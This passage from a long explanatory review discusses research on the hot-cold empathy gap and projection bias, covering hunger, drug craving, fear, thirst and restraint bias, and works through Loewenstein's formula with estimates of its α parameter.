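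The results for men and women fit this account. Read and van Leeuwen had predicted a larger shift among women, because an earlier survey found that more women than men saw sweet foods as unhealthy but pleasurable. Women did choose slightly fewer unhealthy snacks than men in advance and significantly more on the day.

If nearness itself arouses appetite, as Loewenstein holds, part of the immediacy effect might be visceral, even though that part would not depend on how long ago people had eaten. A sated office worker with a Mars bar within reach may want food more than she did at the same hour a week earlier, when she had only been promised the bar. Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day, so they could not have detected such a difference.

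Judged by their on-the-spot choices, participants expected hunger to matter more than it did. The advance choices of sated people differed by 30 points depending on whether they were going to be hungry, but on the day the same two groups differed by only 18 points. For people who had been hungry when they chose in advance, the difference fell from 36 points to 10. This is hard to explain if participants underestimated the effect of hunger, because their advance choices should then have depended on it less than their later choices did.

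Read and van Leeuwen define an empathy gap as a difference between advance choices. This is reasonable, because so many people took chocolate, crisps or nuts on the day itself that hunger could hardly have raised the number further. Their evidence for an empathy gap therefore comes from comparing forecasts, not from the later behaviour they also observed.

The results also suggest that planning to eat fruit may help people to eat it. Among groups that were equally hungry or sated on the day, those that had planned more healthily also ate somewhat more healthily. They should have chosen alike if only hunger on the day mattered. The differences were two people out of 50 among the hungry and six out of 50 among the sated, which could be chance.

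### Craving for opioids and cigarettes

Badger and colleagues (2007) made a similar comparison with people who had much more at stake. They followed 13 abstinent heroin addicts for eight weeks, as Jarrett (2007) describes in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*. The patients were taking buprenorphine, and they made real choices between sums of money and an extra dose of it. They chose sometimes just before a regular dose, while craving, and sometimes just after one. Any extra dose they chose would come five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue.

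Patients who were craving valued the future dose at a median of $60, while those who had just received a dose valued it at $35. The dose and the state in which they would receive it were the same, so the $25 difference is a cold-to-hot gap. At another stage of the study, craving patients chose between money and an immediate extra dose, which they valued at $75. They were also craving when they valued the delayed dose at $60, so delay is the natural explanation for the $15 difference. Present craving and immediate availability both raised patients' valuations, much as present hunger and immediate availability both led Amsterdam's office workers towards chocolate.

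The same six researchers wrote this paper and Giordano and colleagues' paper on withdrawal and patience, and both describe 13 buprenorphine patients over eight weeks. The results very probably come from the same people, so the two papers should not count as independent studies. If the patients are the same, the heavy dropout in the patience experiment affects this one too. The low price may mean that patients who have just taken a dose underestimate next week's craving, or they may foresee it and take the money anyway to try to depend less on the drug.

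In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008), University of Pittsburgh psychologist Michael Sayette and colleagues came closer to measuring a forecast by asking smokers to name a price and later letting them correct it. They assigned 98 smokers to three groups. The University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?* describes the procedure. The hot group went without cigarettes for 12 hours before the first session and then held a lit cigarette without smoking it. The cold group smoked until the session began and held no lit cigarette. Both groups stated the least money they would accept to delay smoking for five minutes in a second session, when they would all have abstained for 12 hours and be holding a lit cigarette. A comparison group attended only the second session.

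At the second session, everyone was craving and could revise their price. Nearly half of the cold group asked for more than they had predicted, compared with a quarter of the hot group. The cold group's average price rose significantly, but the hot group's did not.

The immediacy effect doesn't easily explain this pattern. Putting off a cigarette available now ought to feel harder than agreeing in advance to put one off, but that applies to both groups, and only the cold group raised its price on average. The quarter of hot smokers who asked for more shows how often people raise their price even without a change of state. Subtracting that share from the share of cold smokers who asked for more leaves roughly a quarter of the cold group whose revision the change of state might explain. The true share could be larger, since people may be reluctant to depart from a price they have already named.

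Inexperience cannot explain the error. Smokers are familiar with cravings, as Cancer Research UK noted in *Nicotine cravings hit harder than people imagine* (2008), and they still underestimated the effect of one. Loewenstein, one of Sayette's co-authors, asked how people who have never smoked could foresee the strength of a craving if smokers cannot. His implied conclusion that they could not is plausible, but the experiment did not include any non-smokers.

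### Courage in front of an audience

The same error can make people expect to be braver than they are. In *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2010) offered 61 students $2 each to stand in front of their class in five days' time and tell a funny story. Half the students decided before watching an 82-second clip from the horror film *The Shining*, and half decided after watching it. Five days later, the researchers asked everyone to decide again, this time about performing right away.

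Of the 30 students who decided before the clip whether to perform, ten agreed, but only four were still willing when the time came. Nobody changed from no to yes. Of the 31 who decided after the clip, two agreed, and both later withdrew. Although the clip was unrelated to telling stories to classmates, Van Boven and colleagues argue that the fear it caused let students feel the kind of anxiety that performing would bring, and so made their forecasts more realistic.

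The drop from ten to four shows overconfidence directly, because the researchers observed the same people's later choices. The experiment shows less clearly whether fear made forecasts more accurate because, as the researchers acknowledge, so few of the frightened students agreed at first that hardly any could drop out. Students' first answers also seem to have influenced their final choices, since four students in one group performed and none in the other did, even though both groups faced the same audience on the day.

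In their second experiment, Van Boven and colleagues again used a payment of $2, this time for dancing alone in front of the class for three minutes to James Brown's "Sex Machine". Some of the 207 students received a real offer and had to dance if they accepted, while others only imagined the offer.

| | Would dance for $2 | Average lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Real offer | 3% | $33.34 |
| Imagined offer | 33% | $8.68 |
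| Imagined offer after a frightening or angering film | 12% | $17.01 |

Van Boven and colleagues included the angering film, a clip from *Cry Freedom*, because fear tends to make people avoid risks, while anger tends to make people accept them. If the frightening film had worked only by making students cautious, the angering film should have had less effect or the opposite effect. The two films' effects did not differ significantly. The researchers did not ask students how frightened or angry they felt, because asking can weaken an emotion's influence. They relied instead on earlier studies showing that the clips arouse these emotions.

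In their third experiment, the researchers tried to shift forecasts in the opposite direction. Aerobic exercise temporarily lowers anxiety and raises confidence, so they approached 48 people at a university gym, either before or after a workout, and asked whether they would dance for $5 in front of 20 to 30 students. Half of those who had not yet exercised said yes, compared with 79% of those who had. The lowest price people said they would accept was about $27 before exercise and $13 after. Nobody in this experiment received a real offer, so the researchers' belief that exercise made the forecasts less accurate is an extrapolation from the classroom results.

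Van Boven and colleagues tested whether frightened people simply turn down more requests of any kind by asking 82 students about two ways of earning $5, dancing and transcribing recorded interviews. Among students who had just seen the clip from *The Shining*, 12% said they would dance, compared with 28% of the rest, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Transcription was almost equally popular in both groups, at 45% and 50%. The results are only weak evidence against a general tendency to refuse, because the result for dancing is so uncertain.

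In an older study, Sherman (1980) found the opposite error. People *underestimated* how willing they would be to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that singing to an unseen listener is less embarrassing, and that Sherman's participants were doing researchers a favour, whereas their own performed for money. Both differences might matter, but their experiments varied neither. People may well find it hard to refuse a request made in person, which would be another pressure they fail to foresee.

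The dancing experiment also has a broader problem, because people often answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones even when no strong emotion is involved. They usually overstate what they would pay for things. Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, studied payments to avoid something. They showed 27 people pictures of 50 unpleasant foods, including pigs' feet and canned oysters, and had them bid up to $4 to avoid eating each one. The bids were hypothetical in the first round and real in the second, when anyone whose bid was too low on a randomly chosen trial had to swallow two or three spoonfuls of the food.

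People bid more to avoid eating the disgusting foods when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. This suggests that in the hypothetical round they underestimated their disgust by more than they underestimated the unpleasantness of paying. Carelessness with imaginary money alone would have made the hypothetical bids higher. Brain scans also showed different activity during real choices in the insula and amygdala, regions involved in disgust and fear. But the real round always came second, so seeing the foods again may have contributed to the higher bids.

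### Forecasts compared with behaviour

Some of these experiments include a forecast made in a cold state, a forecast made in a hot state, and an immediate choice. Comparing the three shows how much being in a hot state helped people predict their choices.

| Choice | Forecast when cold | Forecast when hot | Immediate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy snack to eat when hungry | 56% | 78% | 88% and 92% |
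| Price of an extra buprenorphine dose when deprived | $35 | $60 | $75 |
| Telling a funny story for $2 | 33% | 6% | 13% and 0% |
| Dancing for $2 | 33% | 12% | 3% |

(Where the last column has two figures, they are for people who had made their forecast when cold and when hot, in that order. "Hot" in the last two rows means frightened or, for dancing, frightened or angry.)

For snacks, buprenorphine and dancing, forecasts made in a hot state were closer to the immediate choices than cold forecasts were, but they still fell short. The shortfalls may have different causes. The hungry office workers and the craving patients were already in the relevant state, so the immediacy effect is the most likely explanation for them. The students who had watched a film were not facing an audience, and Van Boven and colleagues think the film aroused weaker emotions than a real performance would. The forecasts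 of Sayette's hot smokers, however, did not fall short on average.

The last column does not always show whether particular people were wrong about their own choices. In the studies by Read and van Leeuwen and by Sayette and colleagues, and in the funny-story experiment, the same people made the forecast and the later choice. Badger and colleagues had the same patients make both kinds of choice, but at separate stages of the study. In the dancing experiment, the students who received the real offer had not made a forecast. The gym survey about dancing did not measure later behaviour, so it shows that a person's present state affects the answer but not which answer is right. The same is true of a well-known series of experiments on thirst.

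### Pretzels and water

In *Preschoolers' Current Desires Warp Their Choices for the Future*, Atance and Meltzoff (2006) studied 48 children aged three to five and gave some of them pretzels to make them thirsty. The children then chose between pretzels and water, some for now and others for tomorrow. Those who had not eaten pretzels strongly preferred pretzels for either day. Almost all the thirsty children chose water, whether for now or for tomorrow, according to the University of Washington, where Meltzoff worked.

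Thirst, rather than boredom with pretzels, seems to have led thirsty children to choose water for the next day. When Mahy (2015) let them drink and then asked again, they soon went back to choosing pretzels for the next day.

Children may not have to be thirsty themselves to make this mistake. In *What will you want tomorrow?*, preschoolers who had eaten nothing salty heard that an adult had eaten a bag of crisps and was very thirsty, and then predicted whether she would want crisps or water, either right now or tomorrow. Unlike adults, the children mispredicted what the other person would want. Young children may therefore have trouble understanding that anyone's thirst will pass, as well as being influenced by any thirst of their own.

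In *These Pretzels Are Making Me Thirsty*, Kramer, Goldfarb and colleagues extended the task to 56 older children and 33 adults. After a five-minute break with a cup of 30 pretzel sticks, participants imagined coming back the next day for another break. Only 17% of the nine-year-olds, 31% of the twelve-year-olds and 21% of the adults chose pretzels rather than water for the next day. Of those who chose water, 81% mentioned thirst when explaining their choice. To find out what adults choose when they are not thirsty, the researchers asked 32 students after a class, and 66% chose pretzels. Kramer and colleagues concluded that adults are no better than children at setting their present thirst aside.

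The adult result depends on comparing people in a laboratory with people leaving a class, who may have differed in more than thirst. In *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow*, Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) corrected this by randomly assigning 198 students in the same laboratory either to eat pretzels or to sit quietly. They had decided in advance to test at least three times as many adults as Kramer and colleagues had. They also asked 63 other students after lectures.

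| Adults choosing pretzels for tomorrow | Kramer and colleagues | Mazachowsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| In the laboratory, after eating pretzels | 21% | 20% |
| In the laboratory, without eating pretzels | not tested | 21% |
| After a class, without eating pretzels | 66% | 32% |

The choices of thirsty adults replicated almost exactly, but the preference for pretzels among adults who had not eaten any did not. Without that preference, there is no effect of eating pretzels to explain. In the randomised comparison, eating pretzels made a difference of one percentage point.

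Mazachowsky and colleagues found that thirstier people were more likely to choose water for tomorrow, whether or not they had eaten pretzels. Each one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported thirst was associated with 59% lower odds of choosing pretzels. They took this as a sign that present thirst was driving the choices. But they did not assign thirst in this comparison, and someone who is thirsty today without having eaten anything salty may also be thirsty tomorrow, which would make water a sensible choice. One participant said they chose water because they always drank lots of it.

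The failed part of the replication is not strong evidence that adults can set thirst aside either. Eating the pretzels did not make people much thirstier. Their thirst averaged 1.93 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.73 for those who had sat quietly, although they drank about 45% more water afterwards. Only a fifth of the people who had not eaten pretzels chose them, so thirst could not have lowered the number much. Mazachowsky and colleagues also question whether the task suits adults, since adults do not seem to prefer pretzels.

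This casts doubt on another finding by Kramer and colleagues, that adults who chose pretzels had higher university grades. They took choosing pretzels as a sign that a person had looked past their thirst. Only about seven of their 33 adults chose pretzels. If many adults would want water anyway, choosing it is not a failure of foresight, and the link with grades is hard to interpret.

The pretzel task also doesn't show whether anyone's forecast was wrong, because nobody came back the next day to choose. Participants who imagined another break like the one they had just had could reasonably expect to be thirsty again. A more informative test would offer adults a food they clearly prefer to water when they are not thirsty, tell them whether they will be thirsty when they return, and then let them choose again on the day. This is essentially Read and van Leeuwen's design, with thirst in place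 of hunger. Repeating it with more than 50 people in each group and a direct measure of their hunger or thirst would also show whether the gaps of 22 and 16 points are reliable.

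## Why people mispredict their choices in another state

Someone who has just eaten can try to predict what she will choose when hungry by remembering past hunger, imagining future hunger, or relying on general beliefs about how hunger affects her. Psychologists have found weaknesses in all three methods. They have also asked why people do not learn to predict better after being hungry and full thousands of times.

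### Remembering a state without feeling it

People can remember that something hurt without being able to feel the pain again. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) draws on Robinson and Clore's argument that memory does not keep emotional experiences in a form that people can retrieve later. If it did, Wilson and Gilbert point out, people could replay an old holiday or roller coaster ride and would not need another. People recall what happened, and any feeling that comes with the memory is a new reaction to those details.

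Memory is also selective. How painful people remember a colonoscopy being depends heavily on how much it hurt at its worst and at the end, and hardly at all on whether it took 20 minutes or 30. As the details fade, people rely more on their beliefs about what such experiences are like. McFarland, Ross and DeCourville (1989) found that many women believed menstruation lowered their mood and remembered it doing so, although their daily ratings over several weeks showed no such effect.

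People who cannot re-create a past state may also misjudge what it made them do. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* (Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld, 2006) reports this kind of empathy gap. In one experiment, described by Van Boven and colleagues, pain from ice water lowered participants' scores on a memory test. Participants later judged how much the pain and their own traits had affected their performance, some while ice water hurt them again and others while free of pain. The pain-free participants gave the earlier pain less weight. The researchers found similar results with fatigue, and when people explained someone else's behaviour.

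The difference between the groups shows that present pain affects how people explain the past, but people in pain might blame pain too readily. Van Boven and colleagues report that only the participants in pain judged its influence accurately, which is a stronger claim because it requires knowing how much the pain had actually lowered the scores.

Participants could not correct for their current state even when the researchers told them to, so simple inattention does not explain the error. They seem to have lacked the information they needed, and the instruction did not supply it.

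### Starting from the present and correcting too little

Gilbert, Gill and Wilson (2002), in *The Future Is Now*, propose that people predict how much they will want something later by first noticing how appealing it is now and then correcting for the difference between now and later, usually by too little. For example, a shopper might value pizza at 10 when hungry and 1 when full, and fruit at 4 when hungry and 3 when full. If she is hungry now, will be full when she eats, and makes two-thirds of the necessary correction, she will predict a value of 4 for the pizza and about 3.3 for the fruit, so she will buy the pizza even though she will prefer the fruit when she eats.

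To test the account, the researchers asked hungry and non-hungry people how much they would enjoy eating spaghetti with meat sauce either the next morning or the next evening. Some people were distracted while they answered. According to Wilson and Gilbert, those who weren't distracted made some allowance for the time of day, but the hungry people among them still expected to enjoy spaghetti for breakfast more than the non-hungry people did. Distracted hungry people expected to enjoy it as much in the morning as in the evening.

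The load apparently removed the correction and left the first reaction intact, as expected if the reaction comes easily and the correction takes effort. But the correction was for the time of day, and many people dislike the idea of spaghetti for breakfast whether or not they are hungry. The test is therefore stronger evidence that people correct in a separate step than that they correct for hunger this way.

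Van Boven and colleagues put more weight on ignorance than on effort. They argue that an emotion changes what people attend to, how near events seem, how they interpret ambiguous things and what they feel inclined to do, and that people have little insight into these effects. For instance, threatening objects look physically closer, and depressing music makes people see more sadness and rejection in other people's faces. Someone who does not know that fear has such effects cannot allow for them when predicting how she will act when frightened.

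People with time and a quiet room predict better than people under load, but they still make the error, so effort is not the only limit. Ignorance would explain the remaining error, and also why participants in *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* could not correct their judgements when asked. According to Wilson and Gilbert, people can remove a bias only if they know it is there, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and are able to adjust their answer. An instruction to correct can at most make people aware of the bias and motivate them to correct it.

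People can also mispredict their choices because they misjudge which state they will be in. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) described a job interview to women and asked how they would react to three sexually harassing questions. Most expected to feel angry, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question, and 28% said they would confront the interviewer or leave. When the researchers put the questions to women in what seemed to be a real interview, the main reaction was fear. Every woman answered every question, and none confronted the interviewer or left. The first group did not expect to be afraid, though they may have known well how fear would affect them.

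This research seems to conflict with the impact bias, the well-known finding that people *overestimate* how strongly future events will affect their feelings. Football fans, for example, expect a defeat to upset them for longer than it does. Van Boven and colleagues reply that people overestimate how bad they will feel because they overlook their ability to explain a disappointment away, but underestimate how much a state will change their choices because they overlook their urge to escape it. This explanation works well for a student who backs out of dancing in public, since backing out also ends the embarrassment. It works less well when people underestimate the feeling itself, as when those who have recently been through a break-up feel worse on Valentine's Day than they expected. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that the direction of the error depends on whether a situation draws attention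 towards the emotion or away from it. That is plausible, but it would be more convincing if researchers could predict which way a given situation will draw attention.

### Imagining oneself in another person's place

Exercise made visitors to a campus gym more likely to think that thirst would bother three lost hikers more than hunger would. In *Social projection of transient drive states*, Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) argued that the visitors had answered by imagining themselves in the hikers' place. Van Boven and colleagues later developed this idea into a two-step account. People first predict how they would react in the other person's situation, then adjust for how they think that person differs from them. An error in predicting their own reaction therefore carries over to their prediction about the other person.

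People's descriptions of their own thinking support the first step. When Van Boven and Loewenstein asked students to imagine the feelings of hikers who had lost their food to a bear in Alaska, 79% mentioned putting themselves in the hikers' place. In a follow-up, people did this even for situations they could never be in. The 139 students read about either a man with testicular cancer or a woman whose baby nearly died at birth, and rated how much they had mentally traded places with that person on a scale from −3 to +3. Women averaged 1.27 for the man with cancer, and men averaged 0.98 for the mother. About half the students listed an experience of their own that they considered similar, including "Serious flu" and anger about an unfair grade.

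Feeling that you share someone's experience is a poor guide to how accurately you understand them. Hodges and colleagues (2010) found that new mothers reported more empathy for other new mothers than pregnant women did, and thought they understood those mothers better, but were no better at identifying what the mothers were thinking.

The answers about the hikers also fit the two-step account. Visitors' thirst and warmth predicted their answers about themselves, which in turn predicted their answers about the hikers. Once the researchers controlled for the self-predictions, thirst no longer helped predict the answers about the hikers. This pattern doesn't show which step came first, because the visitors answered both questions in one survey and may have wanted their answers to match.

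An earlier experiment lets us compare the two steps. Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005) asked participants whether they would dance to "Super Freak" before a large audience for $5. The offer was real for some participants and imaginary for others. Everyone also predicted how a randomly chosen participant who faced the real offer would answer.

| | Would dance for $5 | Average lowest price |
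|---|---|---|
| Own answer, real offer | 8% | $53 |
| Own answer, imagined offer | 31% | $21 |
| Prediction for someone else, by people with a real offer | 31% | $19 |
| Prediction for someone else, by people imagining the offer | 36% | $13 |

The correct prediction for someone else was about $53. People who only imagined the offer guessed $40 too low. On the two-step account, $32 of this error came from misjudging themselves and $8 from assuming that others would be less embarrassed than they would be themselves. People with a real offer knew their own price and still guessed $34 too low, so their whole error came from that assumption about others. This false belief cancelled most of the benefit of having a real offer, although Van Boven and colleagues stress mistakes about oneself as a neglected source of mistakes about others.

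The second step can also block projection. O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012) asked people about a politically active student who got lost on a winter hike without food, water or extra clothing. Some participants answered indoors and others outside in the Michigan cold. In a second study, people ate salty snacks with or without water and judged how unpleasant thirst would be for lost hikers. When the hikers shared their politics, 71% of the thirsty participants thought thirst would bother the hikers most, compared with 20% of those who had drunk water. When the hikers held opposing views, the figures were 37% and 25%. O'Brien and Ellsworth wrote in their abstract, reprinted in MindBlog's *We don't project our visceral states onto dissimilar others* (2012), that the effect "evaporated". But a difference of 12 percentage points remained, and Van Boven and colleagues more cautiously call the effect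 reduced.

This limit suggests that people consult their own reactions only when they think these are relevant. If thirst simply brought water to mind, it should have affected judgements about both kinds of hiker. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, likewise found that thirsty people projected their thirst more onto someone they saw as similar to themselves.

People who project their own state onto others less do not necessarily judge them better. A hiker without water gets thirsty whatever his politics, but the thirsty participants, who best understood what thirst is like, largely failed to apply that understanding to their political opponents. O'Brien and Ellsworth worry that the same failure keeps people from understanding the pain of groups they do not belong to. Projecting less onto dissimilar people also does little to prevent mistakes about oneself,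 because few people see their future selves the way they see political opponents.

These errors affect how people treat one another. Nordgren and colleagues found in 2007 that people who were not hungry judged impulsive eating more harshly than hungry people did. In 2011 Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald asked people to evaluate cold, sleep deprivation and solitary confinement as interrogation methods. People who were cold, tired or feeling excluded were more likely to call the corresponding method torture and to say it should be forbidden.

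Relatives who make medical decisions for a patient face a similar problem. *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* reports that they tend to rate the patient's quality of life lower than the patient does. Visceral states are probably only part of the reason, since relatives must also imagine living for years with an illness they do not have.

### Why experience does not remove the error

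People may lose any insight a visceral state gives them soon after the state ends. In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, thirsty people projected their thirst onto others, but stopped doing so once they drank. People can therefore best judge the power of thirst for only a short time, when they are usually busy looking for a drink.

People may also draw the wrong lesson afterwards. A dieter who eats a whole cake and later blames her weak character will resolve to be stronger, but she may still diet on an empty stomach. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* suggests that people in a cold state are prone to this mistake. The mistake can also be discouraging. Participants who attributed a poor performance to their own dispositions were less satisfied with it than those who attributed it to a visceral state.

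Another obstacle is that people forget what they predicted. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, asked American football fans how happy they would be five days after the Super Bowl if their team lost. The 19 fans of the losing team who cared about the game had predicted an average of 3.95 on a seven-point scale, but their actual happiness averaged 4.89. They later recalled predicting an average of 4.47, which made the error seem less than half its actual size. People who don't notice an error have little reason to correct it.

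In another of these studies, students predicted how much an important purchase would affect their happiness, and those who misremembered their predictions most were the least likely to revise their beliefs about purchases. These predictions were about feelings, and most were exaggerated. The same thing could plausibly happen with appetite, though the studies did not test this. Someone who swore off breakfast after a huge dinner might remember, while eating breakfast the next morning, having half expected to eat.

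People may not apply what they learn in one case to another. Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2003) had participants bid for mugs and other trinkets on behalf of a buyer. The bidders tended to offer too little, because people who don't own an object underestimate how reluctant its owner will be to sell it. Their offers rose over four rounds with immediate feedback, but when the researchers introduced a different object of similar value, the first offers were again far too low. The bidders had apparently learned what to offer for a particular object, but not that owners are generally reluctant to sell. Van Boven and colleagues count ownership as a hot state because the prospect of losing something is unpleasant, but attachment to a mug is very different from hunger or pain.

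Too much experience can also cause an empathy gap. Campbell and colleagues (2013) had people copy out a mildly amusing joke either once or five times. Those who copied it five times found it less funny, and expected other people to find it less funny on first hearing. They had first read the joke only minutes before, so having had a feeling recently is evidently not enough to predict it accurately in others once it has worn off.

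### Restraint bias

People who underestimate a craving are likely to overestimate their ability to resist it. Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt (2009) called the tendency to overestimate one's impulse control the "restraint bias", and argued that it leads people to expose themselves to too much temptation. A mistaken forecast made in a cold state can therefore help bring about the hot state that proves it wrong. A former smoker who expects to cope easily will see no harm in an evening with friends who smoke, while one who expects to struggle may stay at home.

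The website Changing Minds describes an experiment in which smokers received the results of a self-control test, then chose how hard to make a challenge to resist a cigarette. Harder versions paid more. Smokers with good test results chose more tempting versions, such as holding the cigarette in their hand instead of leaving it on the desk, and were more likely to give in. Because the researchers supplied the good results, the experiment is better evidence that confidence causes smokers to expose themselves to temptation than a survey of confident and unconfident smokers would be.

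The researchers also followed 55 people from a stop-smoking programme who had all gone at least three weeks without a cigarette. Those who claimed more impulse control tended to say they were making less effort to avoid temptations such as the company of other smokers, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Four months later, people with an inflated sense of their control were more likely to have relapsed. The study cannot show that confidence caused the relapses, because confident people may differ from others in many ways. But their higher relapse rate makes it unlikely that they were confident because they really had more control.

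The researchers concluded more broadly that people try addictive drugs because they believe they could overcome an addiction. This is a reasonable guess, but these participants were already smokers or former smokers.

### Attempts to shrink the gap

Telling people to correct for their state did not work, so researchers have tried giving them some experience of the other state. Frightening students with a film made them less willing to promise to perform in front of their class. Van Boven and colleagues report a similar attempt with people who bid for mugs on a buyer's behalf and kept whatever money they did not spend. Bidders who received a mug of their own offered an average of $6.24 for someone else's, compared with $5.36 from bidders without one, and the bidders with mugs made more profit. But the benefit was modest. In an earlier version of the experiment, bidders without mugs had already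 offered $6.19, when the most profitable offer would have been $8.

Briefly experiencing a state can mislead people about what it is like in the long term. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2012) found that simulating a disability increased people's sympathy and liking for disabled people but lowered their opinion of disabled people's competence. People who wear a blindfold for a few minutes learn what it is like to become blind, but little about living with blindness after years of practice. By the same reasoning, an hour of hunger may help people predict their appetite that evening but be of little help in predicting what a month of dieting would be like.

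Imagining a visceral state is easier than inducing one, and *Mental Simulation of Visceral States Affects Preferences and Behavior* (Steinmetz, Tausen and Risen, 2018) tested whether imagining one changes what people prefer and do. *Imagining bodily states, like feeling full, can affect our future preferences* (Young, 2017) describes an experiment in which 119 people spent 30 seconds imagining themselves in a picture of a very cold or very hot place. Those who imagined the cold reported feeling colder and were keener on warming activities such as a hot bath. Participants may have guessed what the researchers expected, but another experiment offered real food. After imagining being hungry or full for a minute, 111 people chose among popcorn, ice cream and crisps in various sizes, knowing that they would receive one of their choices. Those who had imagined being full chose smaller portions.

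These results qualify the idea that people cannot re-create a visceral state, since they can apparently produce a weak version that is strong enough to affect a choice. Imagining a state, like being in one, changed what people wanted at that moment but not their general preferences. Steinmetz and colleagues hope that the technique will help people anticipate what they will want. It might help a full shopper, for example, to imagine tonight's hunger before choosing tonight's dinner. But the experiments measured how imagination changes present wants, and it could change a forecast without making it more accurate.

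The shopper would also have to imagine being hungry without imagining the pizza. *Imagine Before You Decide* reports that imagining an option makes people slightly more likely to choose it, even when they initially liked the alternatives equally.

Meyvis and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of showing people their old forecasts. Students predicted how much their enjoyment of a jellybean would depend on whether they had just eaten a better or a worse flavour. They expected an average difference of 34.5 millimetres on the rating scale but experienced one of 8.9. They then made the same kind of prediction about ice cream. Students who had just seen their jellybean forecasts predicted a difference 31.8 points smaller than before, while the others reduced theirs by only 11.9 points.

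Part of that contrast is luck, because the published averages imply that the reminded students started with larger predictions, about 41 points against 30 for the others, and so had further to come down. But they also ended lower, at about 9 points against 18, and their 9 was close to what they had experienced with the jellybeans. Unlike the bidders with their mugs, they applied a lesson from one thing to another. A dieter could try the same method by writing down after lunch what she expects to eat at five o'clock and reading the note at six.

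## The projection bias model and its tests in markets and work

A dieter's written note shows how wrong one forecast was. Researchers need a way to quantify such errors to compare them across people, states and goods. Loewenstein and colleagues proposed a model for this in 2003, in which people predict their future tastes by blending the tastes they will actually have with their current ones.

### The formula

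Let s be the person's state at consumption and s′ the state at choice. Her prediction of how much she will value c is

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′).

The first term contains the true future utility, and the second contains the utility c would give her if she stayed as she is now. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 she predicts correctly, and at 1 she expects her tastes not to change. In between, she knows in which direction her tastes will change but underestimates how much.

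The shopper from the first section values pizza at 10 when hungry and 1 when full, and fruit at 4 when hungry and 3 when full. If she is full, is buying for a hungry evening and has an α of 0.4, she predicts values of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 for the pizza and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6 for the fruit. Both forecasts are too low, but she still correctly buys the pizza, as she would with any α below 0.75. If she is hungry and buying for a time when she will be full, the same α of 0.4 leads her to buy pizza when she should buy fruit, as would any α above 0.25. This threshold is lower because she prefers pizza strongly when hungry and fruit only mildly when full.

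When a decision affects many days, people in the model add up the utility they predict for each day, with ordinary discounting and no extra weight on the present. They still abandon plans without expecting to, because their forecasts change whenever their state does. DellaVigna's survey of field evidence, *Psychology and Economics*, therefore classifies self-control problems under non-standard preferences and projection bias under non-standard beliefs.

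In this simple version, the same α applies to every state and in both directions. Loewenstein and colleagues consider that too restrictive for a general definition. Someone who has never taken cocaine may predict her own thirst much better than an addict's craving, and people who are full may foresee hunger better than hungry people foresee being full.

### Putting a number on α

Read and van Leeuwen's office workers chose snacks for the following week, and their answers allow a rough estimate of α. Loewenstein and colleagues suggested taking the groups whose state would be the same next week as showing true preferences. On that reading, 78% of people want an unhealthy snack when hungry and 26% when sated. Of those who were hungry but expected to be sated, 42% chose one, so

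42 = (1 − α) × 26 + α × 78, which gives α = (42 − 26)/52 ≈ 0.31.

Of those who were sated but expected to be hungry, 56% chose one, so α = (78 − 56)/52 ≈ 0.42.

The same calculation applies to prices. In an experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), people who had received a coffee mug asked an average of $6.37 to sell it, and people without one offered $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. We can also apply the calculation to the buprenorphine patients described earlier if we treat the $60 value that craving patients placed on a future dose as its true worth in that state.

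| Prediction | Predicted value | True value | Value in present state | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry workers choosing for a sated time | 42% | 26% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Sated workers choosing for a hungry time | 56% | 78% | 26% | 0.42 |
| Mug owners guessing buyers' price | $3.93 | $1.85 | $6.37 | 0.46 |
| Buyers guessing mug owners' price | $4.39 | $6.37 | $1.85 | 0.44 |
| Patients who had just had a dose, valuing one for a time of craving | $35 | $60 | unknown | at least 0.42 |

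(The last figure assumes that a dose is worth nothing to a patient who doesn't crave it. If it is worth something, α must be larger to produce the same forecast.)

These estimates are close together but rough. The snack figures are shares of people, whereas the formula concerns how much each person values something. How far a share moves when the appeal of chocolate changes also depends on how many people are nearly indifferent between the snacks. This problem is minor here. If people's relative liking for unhealthy snacks follows a bell curve and hunger shifts the whole curve, the estimates become 0.31 and 0.44.

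A harder problem is that shares can't show how the error is spread among people. The average of 0.31 and the four percentages would be the same whether every hungry worker projected about a third of the way or 31% of them ignored the coming change altogether and the rest foresaw it perfectly. The two cases would call for different remedies.

The estimates also depend on which choices count as the true preferences. If we use the snacks people took on the day, the true figures are 70% for sated people and 92% for hungry ones. The advance figures of 42% and 56% are both below that range, so no α between 0 and 1 could produce them. Using the advance choices instead keeps the effect of immediate availability out of the estimate, which is sensible if the aim is to isolate the effect of hunger. But α then measures only part of the difference between what people planned and what they ate.

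Finally, the groups were small, with 50 people in each. Sampling error alone gives each gap a margin of about plus or minus 18 percentage points, so each α could plausibly be close to zero or well above one half. The difference between 0.31 and 0.42 amounts to three people, so it gives no reason to abandon the simple model's single α and little support for it.

### Misjudging the state or its effect

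In the model, people know what state they will be in but underestimate how much it will change their tastes. An alternative assumption is that people know exactly what hunger does but expect to be less hungry than they will be. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that this assumption would make little difference, because a state is only a way of labelling a set of tastes.

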